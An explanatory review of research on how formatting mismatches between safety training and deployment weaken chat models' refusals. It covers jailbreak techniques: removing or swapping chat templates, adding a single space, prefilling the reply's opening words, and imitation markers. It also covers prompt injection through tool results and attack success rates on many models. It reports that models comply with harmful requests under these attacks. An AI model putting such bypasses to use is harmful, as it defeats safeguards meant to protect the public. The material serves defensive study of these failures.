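# How mismatches between training and deployment formatting cause safety failures in language models

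## How a conversation becomes the tokens a model reads

Large language models are programs that continue text, and chat products such as ChatGPT and Claude run on them. Developers train these models to refuse requests for help with serious harm and to keep to limits set by the business deploying them. The training text has one layout, with fixed markers where each speaker's turn begins and ends. In use, text can arrive in a different layout because of a bug, a setting in the serving software, or someone trying to get around the refusals. A *format mismatch* is any difference in layout or encoding between the text used in safety training and the text the model receives in use. Even a mismatch that looks trivial to a person can weaken refusals. *ChatBug* (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) found that several models that refused nearly every harmful request answered many of them once the markers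 were removed.

### From predicting text to refusing requests

A model works on *tokens*, which are pieces of text, each with a number. The *tokenizer*, a program that ships with the model, splits text into these pieces. According to Qwen's *Key Concepts*, the documentation for Alibaba's Qwen models, their vocabulary has a little over 150,000 tokens, and an English token covers three or four characters. Most strings can be split in more than one way. For example, "hello" could be a single token or "he" followed by "llo" (Hugging Face, *Agentic RL*, 2026). The split that the tokenizer produces by default is the *canonical tokenization*.

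Given a sequence of tokens x₁ to xₙ, the model computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next, written p(· | x₁…xₙ). The serving software picks a token according to those probabilities, appends it and runs the model again, until a stop token appears or the text reaches a length limit. A chat model also only continues a sequence of tokens, which is the central point of *Chat templates*, a guide from Hugging Face, the company that maintains the most common open-source library for running models.

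The first stage of training, *pretraining*, uses a huge body of ordinary text to produce a *base model*, which is as likely to continue a question with more questions as with an answer. Developers then train it further on conversations by having it imitate sample replies and by rewarding the better of several replies. *Safety training* is the part of this later stage that teaches a model to refuse harmful requests and stay within set limits. It changes the model's probabilities rather than adding a separate rule-checker, so that after a harmful request in the usual layout, the opening words of a refusal become the likely continuation.

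The tokens before a reply therefore matter, because the model learns to produce the reply with those tokens as context. Thinking Machines' *Tutorial 201*, written for users of the company's training service, includes a sample conversation of 100 tokens. Under the default setting, only the 32 tokens of the last reply count towards training, and the other 68, including turn markers, serve as context. Safety training can also differ between parts of the model's own output that are separated by markers. In its documentation of the format for its open gpt-oss models, OpenAI (2025) warns developers not to show users the channel in which the model reasons, because OpenAI did not train that channel to the same safety standards as the final answer.

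### One question, from message to numbers

An application stores a conversation as a list of messages, each with a *role* and content. The usual roles are "system" for standing instructions, "user" for the person asking and "assistant" for the model, and many formats add one for the results of tools such as a web search. A *chat template*, usually a small program that ships with the model, turns this list into one sequence of text. *Understanding Chat Templates* (Silva, 2025) prints the whole template for Qwen3, which has many branches, including one for conversations with tools, one that drops the model's reasoning from earlier turns, and one for when the caller has switched reasoning off. A model's *native template* is the one its developer trained it with.

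The markers the template inserts are *control tokens* (or special tokens), vocabulary entries reserved for structure. The marker for the start of a turn, for example, is a single token with its own number, however many characters it takes to display.

Thinking Machines provides a sample conversation that uses the Qwen3.6 tokenizer. Up to the first question, the conversation is a list of two messages: a system message, "Answer concisely; at most one sentence per response", and a user message, "What is the longest-lived rodent species?" The table shows the rendered text from top to bottom, with the control tokens described in words.

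| Rendered text | Token numbers | Who determines it |
|---|---|---|
| Turn-start marker, "system", line break | 248045, 8678, 198 | Developer's template, unless the host replaces it |
| "Answer concisely; at most one sentence per response" | 15666, 3413, 284, 943, 26, 506, 1379, 799, 11316, 791, 1965 | Operator |
| Turn-end marker, line break | 248046, 198 | Template |
| Turn-start marker, "user", line break | 248045, 846, 198 | Template |
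| "What is the longest-lived rodent species?" | 3710, 369, 279, 21354, 59769, 19964, 305, 9140, 30 | User |
| Turn-end marker, line break | 248046, 198 | Template |
| Turn-start marker, "assistant", line break | 248045, 74455, 198 | Template, if the caller leaves the generation prompt on |
| Marker that opens the model's reasoning, line break | 248068, 198 | Template, according to the reasoning setting |

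The *developer* trains the model, the *host* runs it on a server, and the *operator* builds the product and writes the system message. One company may be all three. People wrote 20 of the 35 tokens, and the template added the other 15. The tokenizer can split a word into several tokens, as it does with "concisely" (three tokens) and "rodent" (two).

The last five tokens are the *generation prompt*, which a template adds after the final message to mark the start of the model's turn. Hugging Face warns that without it, a model may continue the user's message instead of replying. The *template's last token* is the final input token before the model's answer, here a line break. This token changes easily. For example, when reasoning is switched off, the same template opens the reasoning block and immediately closes it, so the input ends with a blank line after the closing marker.

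Jiang and colleagues write the general form of a prompt with a single user message as

x = b ⊕ r₁ ⊕ m ⊕ e ⊕ b ⊕ r₂

where ⊕ joins sequences of tokens, b is the turn-start token, r₁ the user role, m the message, e the turn-end token and r₂ the assistant role. A system message puts one more block of the same shape in front. Only m belongs to the user. The rest is scaffolding, and the model has met it in every conversation of its safety training.

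Other developers format conversations differently. In Meta's *Llama 3.1* documentation, the role goes between two header markers, and the sample system message opens with a knowledge cut-off and the current date. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6 has a separate opening marker for each role. Mistral-7B-Instruct and Zephyr use different markers even though they were fine-tuned from the same base model.

Before passing texts to the model, servers often group several into a batch. Every text in a batch must have the same number of tokens, so the software adds filler tokens, or *padding*, to the shorter ones. The batch comes with an *attention mask*, which has a 1 for each token the model should take into account and a 0 for each it should ignore. If the 35 tokens above shared a batch with a 50-token prompt, the software would add 15 padding tokens, each with a 0 in the mask. A contributor to Qwen's page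 for its Qwen3-8B model prints a short chat with its mask, and every entry is 1 because a text processed alone needs no padding.

The other step is fitting the conversation within the model's length limit. Software can cut text that is too long (*truncation*) or replace the older part of the conversation with a summary (*compaction*). Coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex use compaction when a session nears its limit.

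### Where deployment can depart from training

The template is the largest single point of difference, and the host decides which one is used. According to Red Hat's *vLLM server arguments*, vLLM, a widely used program for serving models, by default ignores a template sent with a request and uses the host's template or the one stored with the tokenizer. A host can change this setting to accept callers' templates. The developer's original template may also be incorrect. *renderers* (2026), from the AI company Prime Intellect, describes official templates as often "wrong" and in need of repair.

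The operator is meant to write the system message, but if the list of messages doesn't include one, the template may add a default. Qwen2.5's template adds a line naming the model and its maker. Qwen3's does not, so if a team switches between the two models and sends the same list without a system message, the new model's input will start differently.

Text in a user's message can turn into part of the prompt's structure. Thinking Machines types the turn-end marker inside an ordinary string, encodes it and gets back 248046, the number of the real control token. Whether a marker typed by a user has the same effect depends on how the host's software calls the tokenizer. The same question arises for text the user didn't write. If the model had looked up rodents on the web, Qwen's format would have placed the result inside a user turn, between a pair of tags, so whoever wrote the web page would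 have been writing in the part of the prompt where the user's requests go. Llama 3.1 gives tool results their own role. So does OpenAI's gpt-oss format, which ranks that role last when instructions conflict, after system, developer, user and assistant.

Callers can often change the end of the prompt. An automated answer in the vLLM forum thread *How to pass add_generation_prompt=False from client?* explains how to switch off the generation prompt from within a request. Hugging Face's library also lets a caller supply the first words of the reply for the model to continue. This helps callers get well-formed data out of a model, but Jiang and colleagues show that it is also useful to attackers.

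Token boundaries can shift anywhere in the sequence, and the change may not be visible in the rendered text. hamel.dev's *Tokenization Gotchas* compares a fine-tuning program, which encodes pieces of text separately and joins the resulting tokens, with a server that joins the text first and then encodes it. For "Ok", a line break and a turn-start marker, the fine-tuning program produces three tokens and the server produces two. The server loses the line break, although both versions look the same when printed. Long conversations create more chances for such shifts because an agent's software often decodes the model's output into text, extracts a tool call and encodes everything again for the next turn. Prime Intellect describes a case in which a model wrote "false" in a tool call, but its history contained "False" one turn later.

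The host handles padding. Qwen's developers trained without padded sequences and reserved no padding token, so a host has to use another token and rely on the mask to hide it. The caller or operator more often controls length. vLLM lets a request specify which end of an over-long prompt to cut. Keeping only the last 20 tokens of the rodent example removes exactly the 15-token system message, including its turn-start and turn-end markers. The question and the generation prompt remain, so the model answers as usual but without the one-sentence limit. Keeping only the first 20 tokens cuts the prompt off after "What".

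### Accidents and attacks

Most of these differences are accidental. Engineers called the general problem *training-serving skew* before chat models existed. Google defines it as a difference between the input data during training and the input data in serving, and distinguishes changes in the data's format or distribution from differences in the code that prepares the data. The tokenizing server above is a clear case of differing code. Zinkevich's *Rules of Machine Learning*, Google's advice to engineers, lists the skew among the standard pitfalls. An accidental mismatch tends to affect every conversation that passes through the faulty code, usually without an error message, because any sequence of valid token numbers is a valid input.

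Attackers exploit the same sensitivity deliberately. Jiang and colleagues trace the underlying weakness to the template being a rigid format that the model has to follow but the user does not. A user with enough access can leave out control tokens, substitute another model's, or write into the space reserved for the assistant. An attacker can also try many variants and keep whichever works best, so a test of one accidental mismatch is a poor guide to the worst case. Conversely, filtering what users type does not prevent a host from loading the wrong template.

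The consequences also vary. Researchers most often measure whether a model answers a harmful request that it would refuse in its native template. A model may also obey instructions that a stranger has planted in a web page, an email or a tool result, which is known as *prompt injection*. Or it may lose a limit that the user or operator set, as in the truncated example. Losing a one-sentence rule is harmless, but an instruction to ask before deleting files would be in the same part of the prompt and just as easy to cut. This can happen without an attacker and when the request is innocent, so a test made up of harmful requests will miss it.

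### Counting successful attacks

The usual measure is the *attack success rate*, the share of test cases in which the model does the harmful thing asked of it:

attack success rate = harmful responses ÷ requests tried × 100%

The difficulty is deciding which responses are harmful. A quick method searches each response for stock refusals such as "Sorry, I cannot" and counts everything else as a success for the attacker. The alternative is to have a classifier read the response. Jiang and colleagues used Llama Guard 2, a *guard model*, which is a separate classifier built to screen a main model's inputs or outputs.

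They report both figures for the same attacks on a set of 520 harmful requests, and the two can differ widely. With all control tokens removed, the open model Vicuna had an attack success rate of 90.6% by phrase matching and 40.4% by classifier, so the two methods disagreed on at least about 260 of the 520 responses. The likely reason is that a model whose format has broken down often rambles or continues the user's message, neither refusing the request nor helping with it. Phrase matching counts all such text as harmful, so it is especially likely to exaggerate the effect of a format mismatch.

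Phrase matching can also miss harmful responses, because a response can contain a stock apology and still give the harmful content. When attackers supplied the opening words of the reply, Google's Gemini Pro had a harmful response rate of 70.2% by phrase matching and 83.5% by classifier. Classifiers make mistakes too, and may flag a harmless response to an ugly question. The method also changes the baseline. For plain harmful requests in the normal format, Gemini's rate was 10.2% by phrase matching and 2.1% by classifier, so rates before and after a format change are comparable only if the same method measured both.

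## How far refusal falls when the template is changed or missing

In 2024 Jiang and colleagues tested eight chat models, all since superseded, with the 520 harmful instructions of AdvBench, a public test set. They sent every instruction in the native template to get a baseline, then changed the format for the five models whose interface allowed it. One change removed all control tokens and role labels, leaving only the instruction. Two others replaced the native template with ChatML, an OpenAI format that encloses every turn in markers, or with the Vicuna model's simpler template, which only labels the speakers. The table gives the attack success rates for these five models in percent, measured first by phrase matching and then by a classifier.

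| Model | Native template | No control tokens | Vicuna's template | ChatML |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 5.6 / 3.7 | 90.6 / 40.4 | native | 52.3 / 37.9 |
| Mistral-7B | 24.0 / 22.9 | 65.2 / 55.6 | 10.8 / 4.6 | 12.9 / 9.0 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.4 / 0.0 | 17.1 / 12.7 | 0.2 / 0.0 | 5.6 / 3.3 |
| Llama-3-8B | 1.1 / 0.0 | 65.4 / 50.0 | 1.2 / 1.5 | 1.3 / 0.2 |
| GPT-3.5 | 9.6 / 6.3 | 86.5 / 76.9 | 86.2 / 77.7 | – |

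Llama-3-8B shows the contrast most clearly. Without control tokens, it went from refusing nearly all the requests to answering at least half of them. With Vicuna's template, which it was not trained on, it refused about as reliably as with its own.

Jiang and colleagues conclude that refusals carry over from one template to another. This is probably because a foreign template still presents the text as a question followed by a place for an assistant's answer. The open models' tokenizers had no control tokens for ChatML's markers and split each one into several ordinary tokens, so Llama-3 received unfamiliar punctuation around the familiar words "user" and "assistant". A bare instruction doesn't show that a question has ended or that an assistant should reply. It looks like ordinary pretraining text, and the model tends to continue it that way. In a separate check on 50 instructions, removing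 the control tokens made a chosen harmful response about ten billion times more probable. An increase this large was possible because safety training had pushed the starting probability close to zero.

The pattern has exceptions. GPT-3.5 did as badly under Vicuna's template as with no template. Mistral refused more often under both foreign templates than under its own. Vicuna and Llama-2 share a tokenizer, so vocabulary cannot explain why ChatML produced 52.3% on Vicuna and 5.6% on Llama-2 by phrase matching. The difference probably comes from their training.

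### Broken text counted as harm

Vicuna's two figures without control tokens probably differ because phrase matching counts rambling as harm. Gu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *ASCII Attack*, measured how often this happens in a newer model, Google's Gemma 4 31B. They ran 640 harmful prompts, half disguised as requests for feedback on art and half asked plainly, each with and without the chat template.

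With the template, 0.3% of replies to disguised requests were degenerate, meaning empty, very short or stuck in repetition. Without it, 76.9% were, almost all of them repetition loops. Phrase matching does not count these loops as refusals because they contain no apology, so the measured difference in refusal between the two conditions was 52.5 percentage points, even though most of the replies without the template were useless.

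Classifiers were more reliable, but still made many errors. When the template was removed from the disguised requests, the share of responses flagged as harmful rose from 1.6% to 19.7% with the guard model Llama Guard 3 and from 7.0% to 15.8% with another, WildGuard. With a third judge, from the JailbreakBench test suite, it fell from 25.6% to 13.4%. Gu and colleagues examined the responses flagged without the template and found that 82% of Llama Guard's were degenerate text, as were 86% of WildGuard's and 59% of JailbreakBench's. They concluded that the data could not be used to estimate the template's effect on harm. Vicuna's 40.4% came from an earlier version of Llama Guard, so it is a better figure than 90.6% but may still be too high.

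### Newer and larger models

*TEMPLATEFUZZ* (Shen, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) repeated the ChatBug tests on a wider range of open models and counted repetitive or meaningless output as a failure for the attacker. It judged responses with an improved set of matching rules, which agreed with human labels on 88% of 520 sample responses. Attacks on Llama-3-8B without a template still succeeded 67.1% of the time, close to the older figure, so broken text does not account for most of that result. Without the template, the model's accuracy on general-knowledge questions also fell by about 30%.

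Some newer models held up better. Without a template, Gemma3-4B reached 21.5%, Qwen3-8B 12.5% and Qwen2.5-7B 5.8%, from baselines under 3%. But Qwen3-8B reached 56.7% and 37.5% under two substituted templates, far worse than with no template and the reverse of the ChatBug pattern. The most effective of ChatBug's six fixed attacks averaged 22.3% across six models with 13 to 70 billion parameters.

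Tests of fixed template changes understate what a determined attacker can do. Shen and colleagues also wrote a program that searches for harmful templates by rewriting the system message, the role labels, the markers between turns and the generation prompt, and keeps the changes that work. After 100 rounds, the best template for each of twelve open models had an average success rate of 90.5%, with almost no loss of accuracy on ordinary questions. Some rewrites changed the wording of messages as well as the layout, so this figure doesn't measure the effect of format alone. But when the search could change only the markers between turns, the success rate on Llama-2-7B still rose from 0% to 55.2%. That model had looked nearly immune in a 2024 test of only two foreign templates.

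Guo, Ma and colleagues (2026) report more baselines in *On-Policy Distillation for LLM Safety*, which is mainly about repairing models after harmful fine-tuning. Before tampering with three models, they sent each one 700 harmful prompts in its native template, a minimal template, and a custom template like one an attacker might write. Another language model judged the answers.

| Model, before any tampering | Native template | Minimal template | Bespoke template |
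|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 1.7% | 18.6% | 0.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 9.3% | 29.6% | 11.6% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 2.4% | 6.7% | 49.9% |

Every model answered more harmful prompts in the minimal template than in its own, about eleven times as many for Llama-2 and about three times as many for the other two. Gemma-2 looked the most robust of the three in the earlier columns but answered half the prompts in the last. That figure is hard to reconcile with Guo and colleagues' description of an untampered model's refusals as largely independent of the template. Testing Gemma-2 only in the native and minimal templates would not have revealed the problem.

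The native template sometimes even raises the risk. *Incomplete Prompt Jailbreaks in Large Language Models* (2026) compares harmful prompts with and without the chat template on two instruction-tuned models. The template reduced successful attacks on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct but increased them on Qwen3-4B. These results, like Mistral's in 2024, mean that distance from the native template cannot be used as a measure of danger.

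### One extra space

Lin, Brown and colleagues (2024), in *Single Character Perturbations Break LLM Alignment*, found that even a single space after the end of the template could stop Vicuna from refusing. They discovered this through a mistake in another experiment, then tested the space on eight open models of six to eight billion parameters. They used 100 AdvBench instructions and judged the outputs by phrase matching, which agreed with a manual check in 74 of 80 cases.

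The share of requests that Vicuna-7B failed to refuse rose from 3% to 100%. It rose from 36% to 100% for Guanaco-7B, from 8% to 62% for ChatGLM-6B and from 21% to 58% for Mistral-7B. Lin and colleagues count six of the eight models as vulnerable, which is a little high because it includes Falcon-7B, which rose from 73% to 84%, and MPT-7B, which rose from 15% to 21%. Llama-2 stayed at 0% and Llama-3 reached 3%. Size gave limited protection, as Vicuna-13B still rose from 1% to 72%.

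Their explanation is based on how tokenizers handle spaces. Tokenizers merge characters that often occur together, so in English a space usually forms one token with the word after it. A lone space is a rare token that appears in particular contexts. Lin and colleagues ran 10,000 samples of web text through the models' tokenizers and found that a lone space most often came before a number. When they added the space to the prompt, many of the models began their answers with a number, which none had done without it. They suggest that the space leads the model to start a numbered list, which replaces the opening words of a refusal.

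Llama-2 has the same tokenizer as Vicuna, but it begins every answer with a space, so a space in that position is normal for it. To test whether this protects a model, Lin and colleagues fine-tuned two copies of Vicuna-7B on the same 1,000 instructions, adding a space before each answer for only one copy. The attack that appends a space then succeeded 99% of the time on the copy trained without the spaces and 23% of the time on the copy trained with them. This is good evidence that training with a space in that position helps, but weaker evidence for the claim about lists. Attacks that used punctuation marks instead of a space still worked against the copy trained with spaces.

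An engineer can easily add a space to a template by accident, and the usual quality checks may not catch it. Lin and colleagues found that the extra space only slightly lowered Mistral's score on school mathematics problems but nearly tripled the share of harmful requests the model did not refuse.

### Text in the model's own turn

In the second ChatBug attack, the caller leaves the template intact but writes the first words of the reply after the generation prompt, and the model continues from there. If x is the formatted prompt and s is the supplied opening, the model's first token comes from p(· | x ⊕ s) instead of p(· | x). Safety training mainly makes a refusal likely at the start of a reply, which the caller has already written. After a few words of agreement, the most probable continuation is the rest of a helpful answer.

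Jiang and colleagues found that each additional token they supplied made the harmful response more likely. A short, generic phrase of agreement raised the attack success rate, as measured by a classifier, from 0.0% to 84.2% on Llama-3, 36.4% on Llama-2 and 24.2% on Claude 3 Opus.

*What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (Li, Zhen and colleagues, 2026) tested 32 open models of 3 to 235 billion parameters with the same encouraging text placed either at the end of the user's message or at the start of the reply. The two prompts differed only in whether the text came before or after the tokens that hand over to the assistant. With the models' reasoning switched off, a strongly worded version raised the average attack success rate by 5.0 percentage points in the user's message and 41.4 points in the reply. With reasoning on, the increases were 2.8 and 34.6 points.

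Reasoning protected some models. With the strongest prefilled opening, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b gave no harmful answers to AdvBench when it could reason first, and harmful answers to 35.2% of the requests when it could not. Whoever controls the prompt can usually remove this protection. In *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks*, Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine (2026) did so by leaving the reasoning part of the gpt-oss format empty and writing directly into the final answer.

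They tried 23 kinds of opening, with five variants of each, across 50 models and 179 requests, mostly about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They counted a response as a success only when two separate judges rated it substantially helpful. The best single kind of opening worked on 74% of requests to GLM-4.7 and on over 90% of requests to Kimi-K2-Thinking, DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss. The gpt-oss figure is much higher than Li and colleagues' figure, at least partly because an attacker with five variants of the best of 23 kinds of opening has many more chances to succeed. Larger models were generally no more robust than smaller ones from the same family.

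Some hosted services let customers write the start of a reply. In 2024 Anthropic allowed this for Claude, and Microsoft's Azure service went further and let customers write the entire prompt for GPT-3.5, control tokens included. OpenAI's own service allowed neither. As of January 2026, Li and colleagues listed Gemini 3, Claude, DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Mistral as accepting a customer's opening, though a provider can withdraw the feature with any new model. Their results on AdvBench vary enormously:

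| Hosted model | Plain request | With a supplied opening |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 0.8% | 83.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 1.5% | 75.8% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, chat interface | 1.7% | 59.6% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 2.5% | 7.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.9% | 3.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.2% | 0.2% |

Claude's service accepted the supplied opening and the model still refused almost everything, so offering this feature doesn't necessarily cause a large drop in refusals. The GPT-5.2 result is harder to interpret because, although Li and colleagues sent the same list of messages, OpenAI's interface may not have treated the last message as the start of an unfinished reply.

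### What hosted services prevent

Most of these attacks are impossible for customers of a company that hosts its own models. Customers send a list of messages and the company's software applies the template, so they cannot remove the control tokens or add a space after them. Jiang and colleagues, for example, could not run their ChatBug format changes against Gemini or Claude. An attacker can still type imitation markers inside an ordinary message. Shen and colleagues did this against five commercial models, and their best template succeeded on between 40% and 100% of 100 requests. Fixing the template does not solve this problem, because it lies in how the host handles user text.

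How far refusal falls also depends on whether the host offers a way around the template. Li and colleagues sent plain AdvBench requests, with no attack text, to DeepSeek V3.2 through both its chat interface and its interface for filling in missing text. The attack success rate was 1.7% through chat and 40.6% through the text-filling interface. Supplying an opening raised the text-filling figure to 93.5%. The judge was a guard model, so some of the 40.6% may be the kind of broken text that Gu and colleagues found, but the gap is large for what the company sells as one model. The serving program vLLM also has a raw completion endpoint, which Li and colleagues used to build their prompts for the open models. A host that leaves such an endpoint open to the public gives every caller control of the template.

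The person running a model with public weights controls everything. Struppek and colleagues point out that this person can switch off any outside filter, which leaves only the refusals trained into the model. Someone determined to misuse an open model can also use one of the freely available copies with the refusals stripped out. Struppek and colleagues used such a copy to write most of their openings. So for open models, the format attacks add convenience more than a new capability.

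A company that serves Llama-3 or Gemma-2 to the public may accidentally load the wrong template and lose much of the model's safety training, even though it wants the refusals to work. Its customers would have no easy way to tell. Gu and colleagues advise researchers who test a model through an outside provider to treat the template as unknown, since the provider may have substituted its own.

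## Why refusal depends on the template's tokens

Llama-3-8B refused nearly every harmful request in its native template but answered at least half of the same requests without it. Either removing the template stopped the model from detecting that the requests were harmful, or the model still detected the harm but this no longer led it to refuse. Studies of chat models' internals mostly support the second explanation. A signal that the request is harmful appears at the request's last token, and the signal that drives a refusal forms a few tokens later, in the part of the prompt that the template supplies.

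### Hidden states, probes and directions

A language model passes its tokens through a stack of layers. After each layer it holds a long list of numbers for every token, called the token's *hidden state*. Each layer adds to this state. Leong, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Safeguarded Ships Run Aground?*, write the update for the token at position i and layer ℓ as

xᵢ(ℓ) = xᵢ(ℓ−1) + aᵢ(ℓ) + mᵢ(ℓ)

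where a is the output of *attention*, which brings in information from other tokens, and m is the output of a small network (an MLP) that processes each token separately.

Each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so the hidden state at the request's last token can reflect the whole request but nothing after it. The hidden state at the template's last token can reflect everything before it, and the model uses that state to compute the first token of its answer. The rodent example uses Qwen's template, which adds seven tokens after the request's last token, the question mark. Llama-3's template adds five.

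A *linear probe* tests whether a hidden state x contains some piece of information. It computes a score w · x + b, with w and b fitted on labelled examples, such as harmful and harmless requests. If the scores separate the two groups on new examples, a linear function can recover the information from the hidden state.

Researchers can also change hidden states. In 2024 Arditi and colleagues found that a single direction mediates refusal. This *refusal direction* is the difference between two averages, usually taken at the template's last token:

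r = mean hidden state for harmful requests − mean hidden state for harmless requests

Adding r to a model's hidden states, a form of *steering*, makes the model refuse harmless requests. Removing each state's component along r suppresses refusals of harmful requests.

### Harmfulness and refusal as separate signals

In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) noticed that chat models refused far fewer harmful requests when the template tokens after the instruction were missing. This led them to question many researchers' assumption that the refusal direction also represents harmfulness. Each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens, so removing the later template tokens cannot change the hidden state at the request's last token. Refusals therefore fell even though whatever the model had encoded about the request by that point was intact. The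 ChatBug test of a missing template is less clear evidence on this point because it also removed tokens before the request, which can change how the model processes the request.

Zhao and colleagues then examined harmful requests that the model answered and harmless requests that it refused. At the request's last token, the hidden state of an answered harmful request was close to those of other harmful requests. At the template's last token, it was close to those of harmless requests that the model had answered. Refused harmless requests showed the reverse pattern. So the state at the request's last token reflects the request's content, while the state at the template's last token reflects whether the model will refuse.

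To test causation, Zhao and colleagues computed a *harmfulness direction* in the same way as the refusal direction, but at the request's last token. In Llama-2 the two directions have a cosine similarity of only about 0.1, where 1 means identical and 0 means perpendicular. Steering with either direction made models refuse harmless requests, so refusals alone could not distinguish the two. The researchers therefore added a question to each request about whether it could cause harm, and the model had to answer "Certainly" if so and "No" otherwise.

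For a harmless request, such as how to make a cake, the model answered "No". Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction left it unchanged. For a harmful request, reversing the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "Certainly" to "No".

The harmfulness result is more convincing than the refusal result. The harmfulness direction produced refusals in one setting and an affirmative answer in the other, so it can't just make refusal words more likely. The refusal direction is harder to interpret, because "No" is both the correct answer about a cake and a word of refusal. When a reader of their post about the work objected that answering "No" is different from declining to answer, Zhao and colleagues agreed that the refusal direction may work shallowly, by making refusal words more likely. The refusal direction, which forms at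 the template's last token, may therefore be closer to a choice of opening words than to a judgement about the request.

The harmfulness signal can also reveal attacks that get past refusal. Zhao and colleagues built a detector, Latent Guard, that classifies requests using the model's own hidden states. On persuasion attacks against Qwen2, it was 75% accurate, compared with 17.8% for the guard model Llama Guard 3. *HARC* (2026) also starts from the separation between the harmfulness and refusal signals, and presents a training method for tying them together.

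### How the template passes the signal on

Leong and colleagues studied the step between the two positions in six chat models from the Gemma-2, Llama and Mistral families. They paired harmful requests with harmless ones of the same length in tokens, then measured where the template's last token directs its attention. A model has many attention heads, which work in parallel. For each head, they added up the attention on a region R, either the request or the template tokens after it, and averaged over the examples to get α. The shift is

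δ(R) = α(R, harmful requests) − α(R, harmless requests)

In all six models, harmful requests tended to shift attention from the request towards the template. One attention head in Llama-3-8B focused on the word "tea" in a harmless request but on the template's word "assistant" when the request was harmful.

Attention alone doesn't show that the information matters, so Leong and colleagues used *activation patching*, which runs the model on one input while replacing some of its internal values with values from another input. They ran each harmful request with values from its harmless partner and used a probe to estimate whether the model would comply. Replacing the information the last token gets from the other template tokens shifted the probe's estimate strongly towards compliance, even when they changed only a few attention heads. Replacing the information it gets directly from the request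 had a much smaller effect.

The template tokens thus seem to relay information about the request to the last token, which relies mainly on them when the model begins its answer. Leong and colleagues describe safety as anchored in the template. When they interfered with the template positions while the models were writing full answers, the attack success rate increased greatly, even though the harmful requests stayed the same.

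Leong and colleagues tried to detach safety from the template by intervening while the model is answering. They found that probes trained at template positions could also recognise harmful content in the answer as it appeared. When a probe detected such content, they steered the model's hidden states to counter the attack, which significantly reduced attack success rates. This gives the model another chance to stop after the template's last token, but it requires running the probe and the steering alongside the model.

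### The signals in 138 fine-tuned models

If refusal depends on the signal at the template's last token, the two should weaken together. Cao, Lyu and colleagues tested this in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026) by changing the model but not the template. Fine-tuning on harmless data often weakens refusals. Llama-3.1-8B began to answer a request for help with robbing a bank after training on 1,600 examples of general instructions, but it still refused after the same amount of training on school mathematics problems.

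Cao and colleagues fine-tuned eight models of 8 to 32 billion parameters on five datasets: two of general instructions and one each of coding tasks, mathematics problems and medical exam questions. Most runs used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights instead of the whole model, but 18 trained all the weights. With three random seeds for each combination of model and dataset, they produced 138 fine-tuned models. In 84 of these, the share of harmful requests that the model answered rose by at least 10 percentage points, which they count as weakened refusal.

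On each original model, they trained probes to separate harmful from harmless requests at both positions, then applied the same probes unchanged to the fine-tuned versions. A new probe would show only that the information is present in some form. A frozen one shows whether it is still where the original model had it. They measured the separation as

d′ = (mean score for harmful requests − mean score for harmless requests) ÷ pooled standard deviation

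and divided the value after fine-tuning by the value before. A result of 1 means that the probe separates the groups as well as it originally did.

| | Request's last token | Template's last token |
|---|---|---|
| Median separation retained where refusal weakened | 1.03 | 0.38 |
| Median separation retained where refusal held | 1.01 | 0.87 |
| Harmful requests below the original threshold where refusal weakened | At most 3% | Median 39% |
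| Rank correlation between separation retained and rise in compliance | 0.16 | −0.87 |

At the request's last token, the retained separation between harmful and harmless requests was between 0.97 and 1.13 in all 138 models, including one that answered 91.7% of harmful requests. At the template's last token, harmful requests moved towards the harmless side, while harmless requests did not move. The correlation with compliance also held within each original model, where it ranged from −0.93 to −0.69.

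The drift was largest for the requests that a model went on to answer, as three examples from Llama-3.1-8B show. Each cell gives the value before and after fine-tuning on general instructions, on a scale where 0 is the original model's average for harmless requests and 1 is its average for harmful ones.

| Subject of the request | Request's last token | Template's last token | Answer after fine-tuning |
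|---|---|---|---|
| Tools for collecting email addresses | 0.84 → 0.90 | 0.65 → 0.01 | Complies |
| Stealing personal information | 1.23 → 1.37 | 0.97 → 0.99 | Stock refusal |
| Growing antibiotic-resistant bacteria | 0.81 → 0.85 | 0.97 → 0.30 | Declines with a warning |

Cao and colleagues caution that a probe shows what information a hidden state carries, not whether the model uses it, and they make no causal claim about either position. The fading signal could cause the weaker refusals or merely accompany them. The timing of the changes suggests that the signal may change first. In one set of runs that ended with weakened refusal, the separation at the template's last token had fallen to 0.50 after 25 of the 200 training steps, close to its final 0.45, while compliance had risen by only 9 of its eventual 22 points.

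Some change at this position is unavoidable, because fine-tuning trains the model on answers and the model computes their first token there. A frozen probe for request length, which is unrelated to harm, also lost separation, falling to 0.72 where refusal held and 0.58 where it weakened. The gap between these two groups was much larger for the harmfulness probe. Part of that probe's loss occurred because fine-tuning rearranged the information. Where refusal had weakened, new probes trained on each fine-tuned model retained 0.67, compared with 0.38 for the frozen ones.

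Retention at the request was near-perfect partly because the harmful and harmless test requests came from different collections. On requests from other collections, the models with weakened refusal retained a median of 0.84 at the request's last token, still well above the 0.46 at the template's last token. On these other requests, the original models' probes at the request's last token caught only 27% to 51% of the harmful ones at their original thresholds, so anyone using such a probe as a monitor would need to recalibrate it.

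The original models' mistakes fit the separate roles that Zhao and colleagues proposed for the last token of the request and the last token of the template. Chat models tend to refuse harmless requests written to look harmful. The probe at the template's last token wrongly flagged 47% to 83% of these requests, while the probe at the request's last token flagged only 1% to 6%.

### Why the opening words matter

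In 2024 Qi and colleagues argued that safety training is *shallow*, meaning that it mainly changes the probabilities of the first few answer tokens. This helps explain why the template's last token matters so much. The model's output at that position determines whether the answer opens with an apology or an agreement, and most of the rest of the answer follows from the opening, even when an attacker supplies it.

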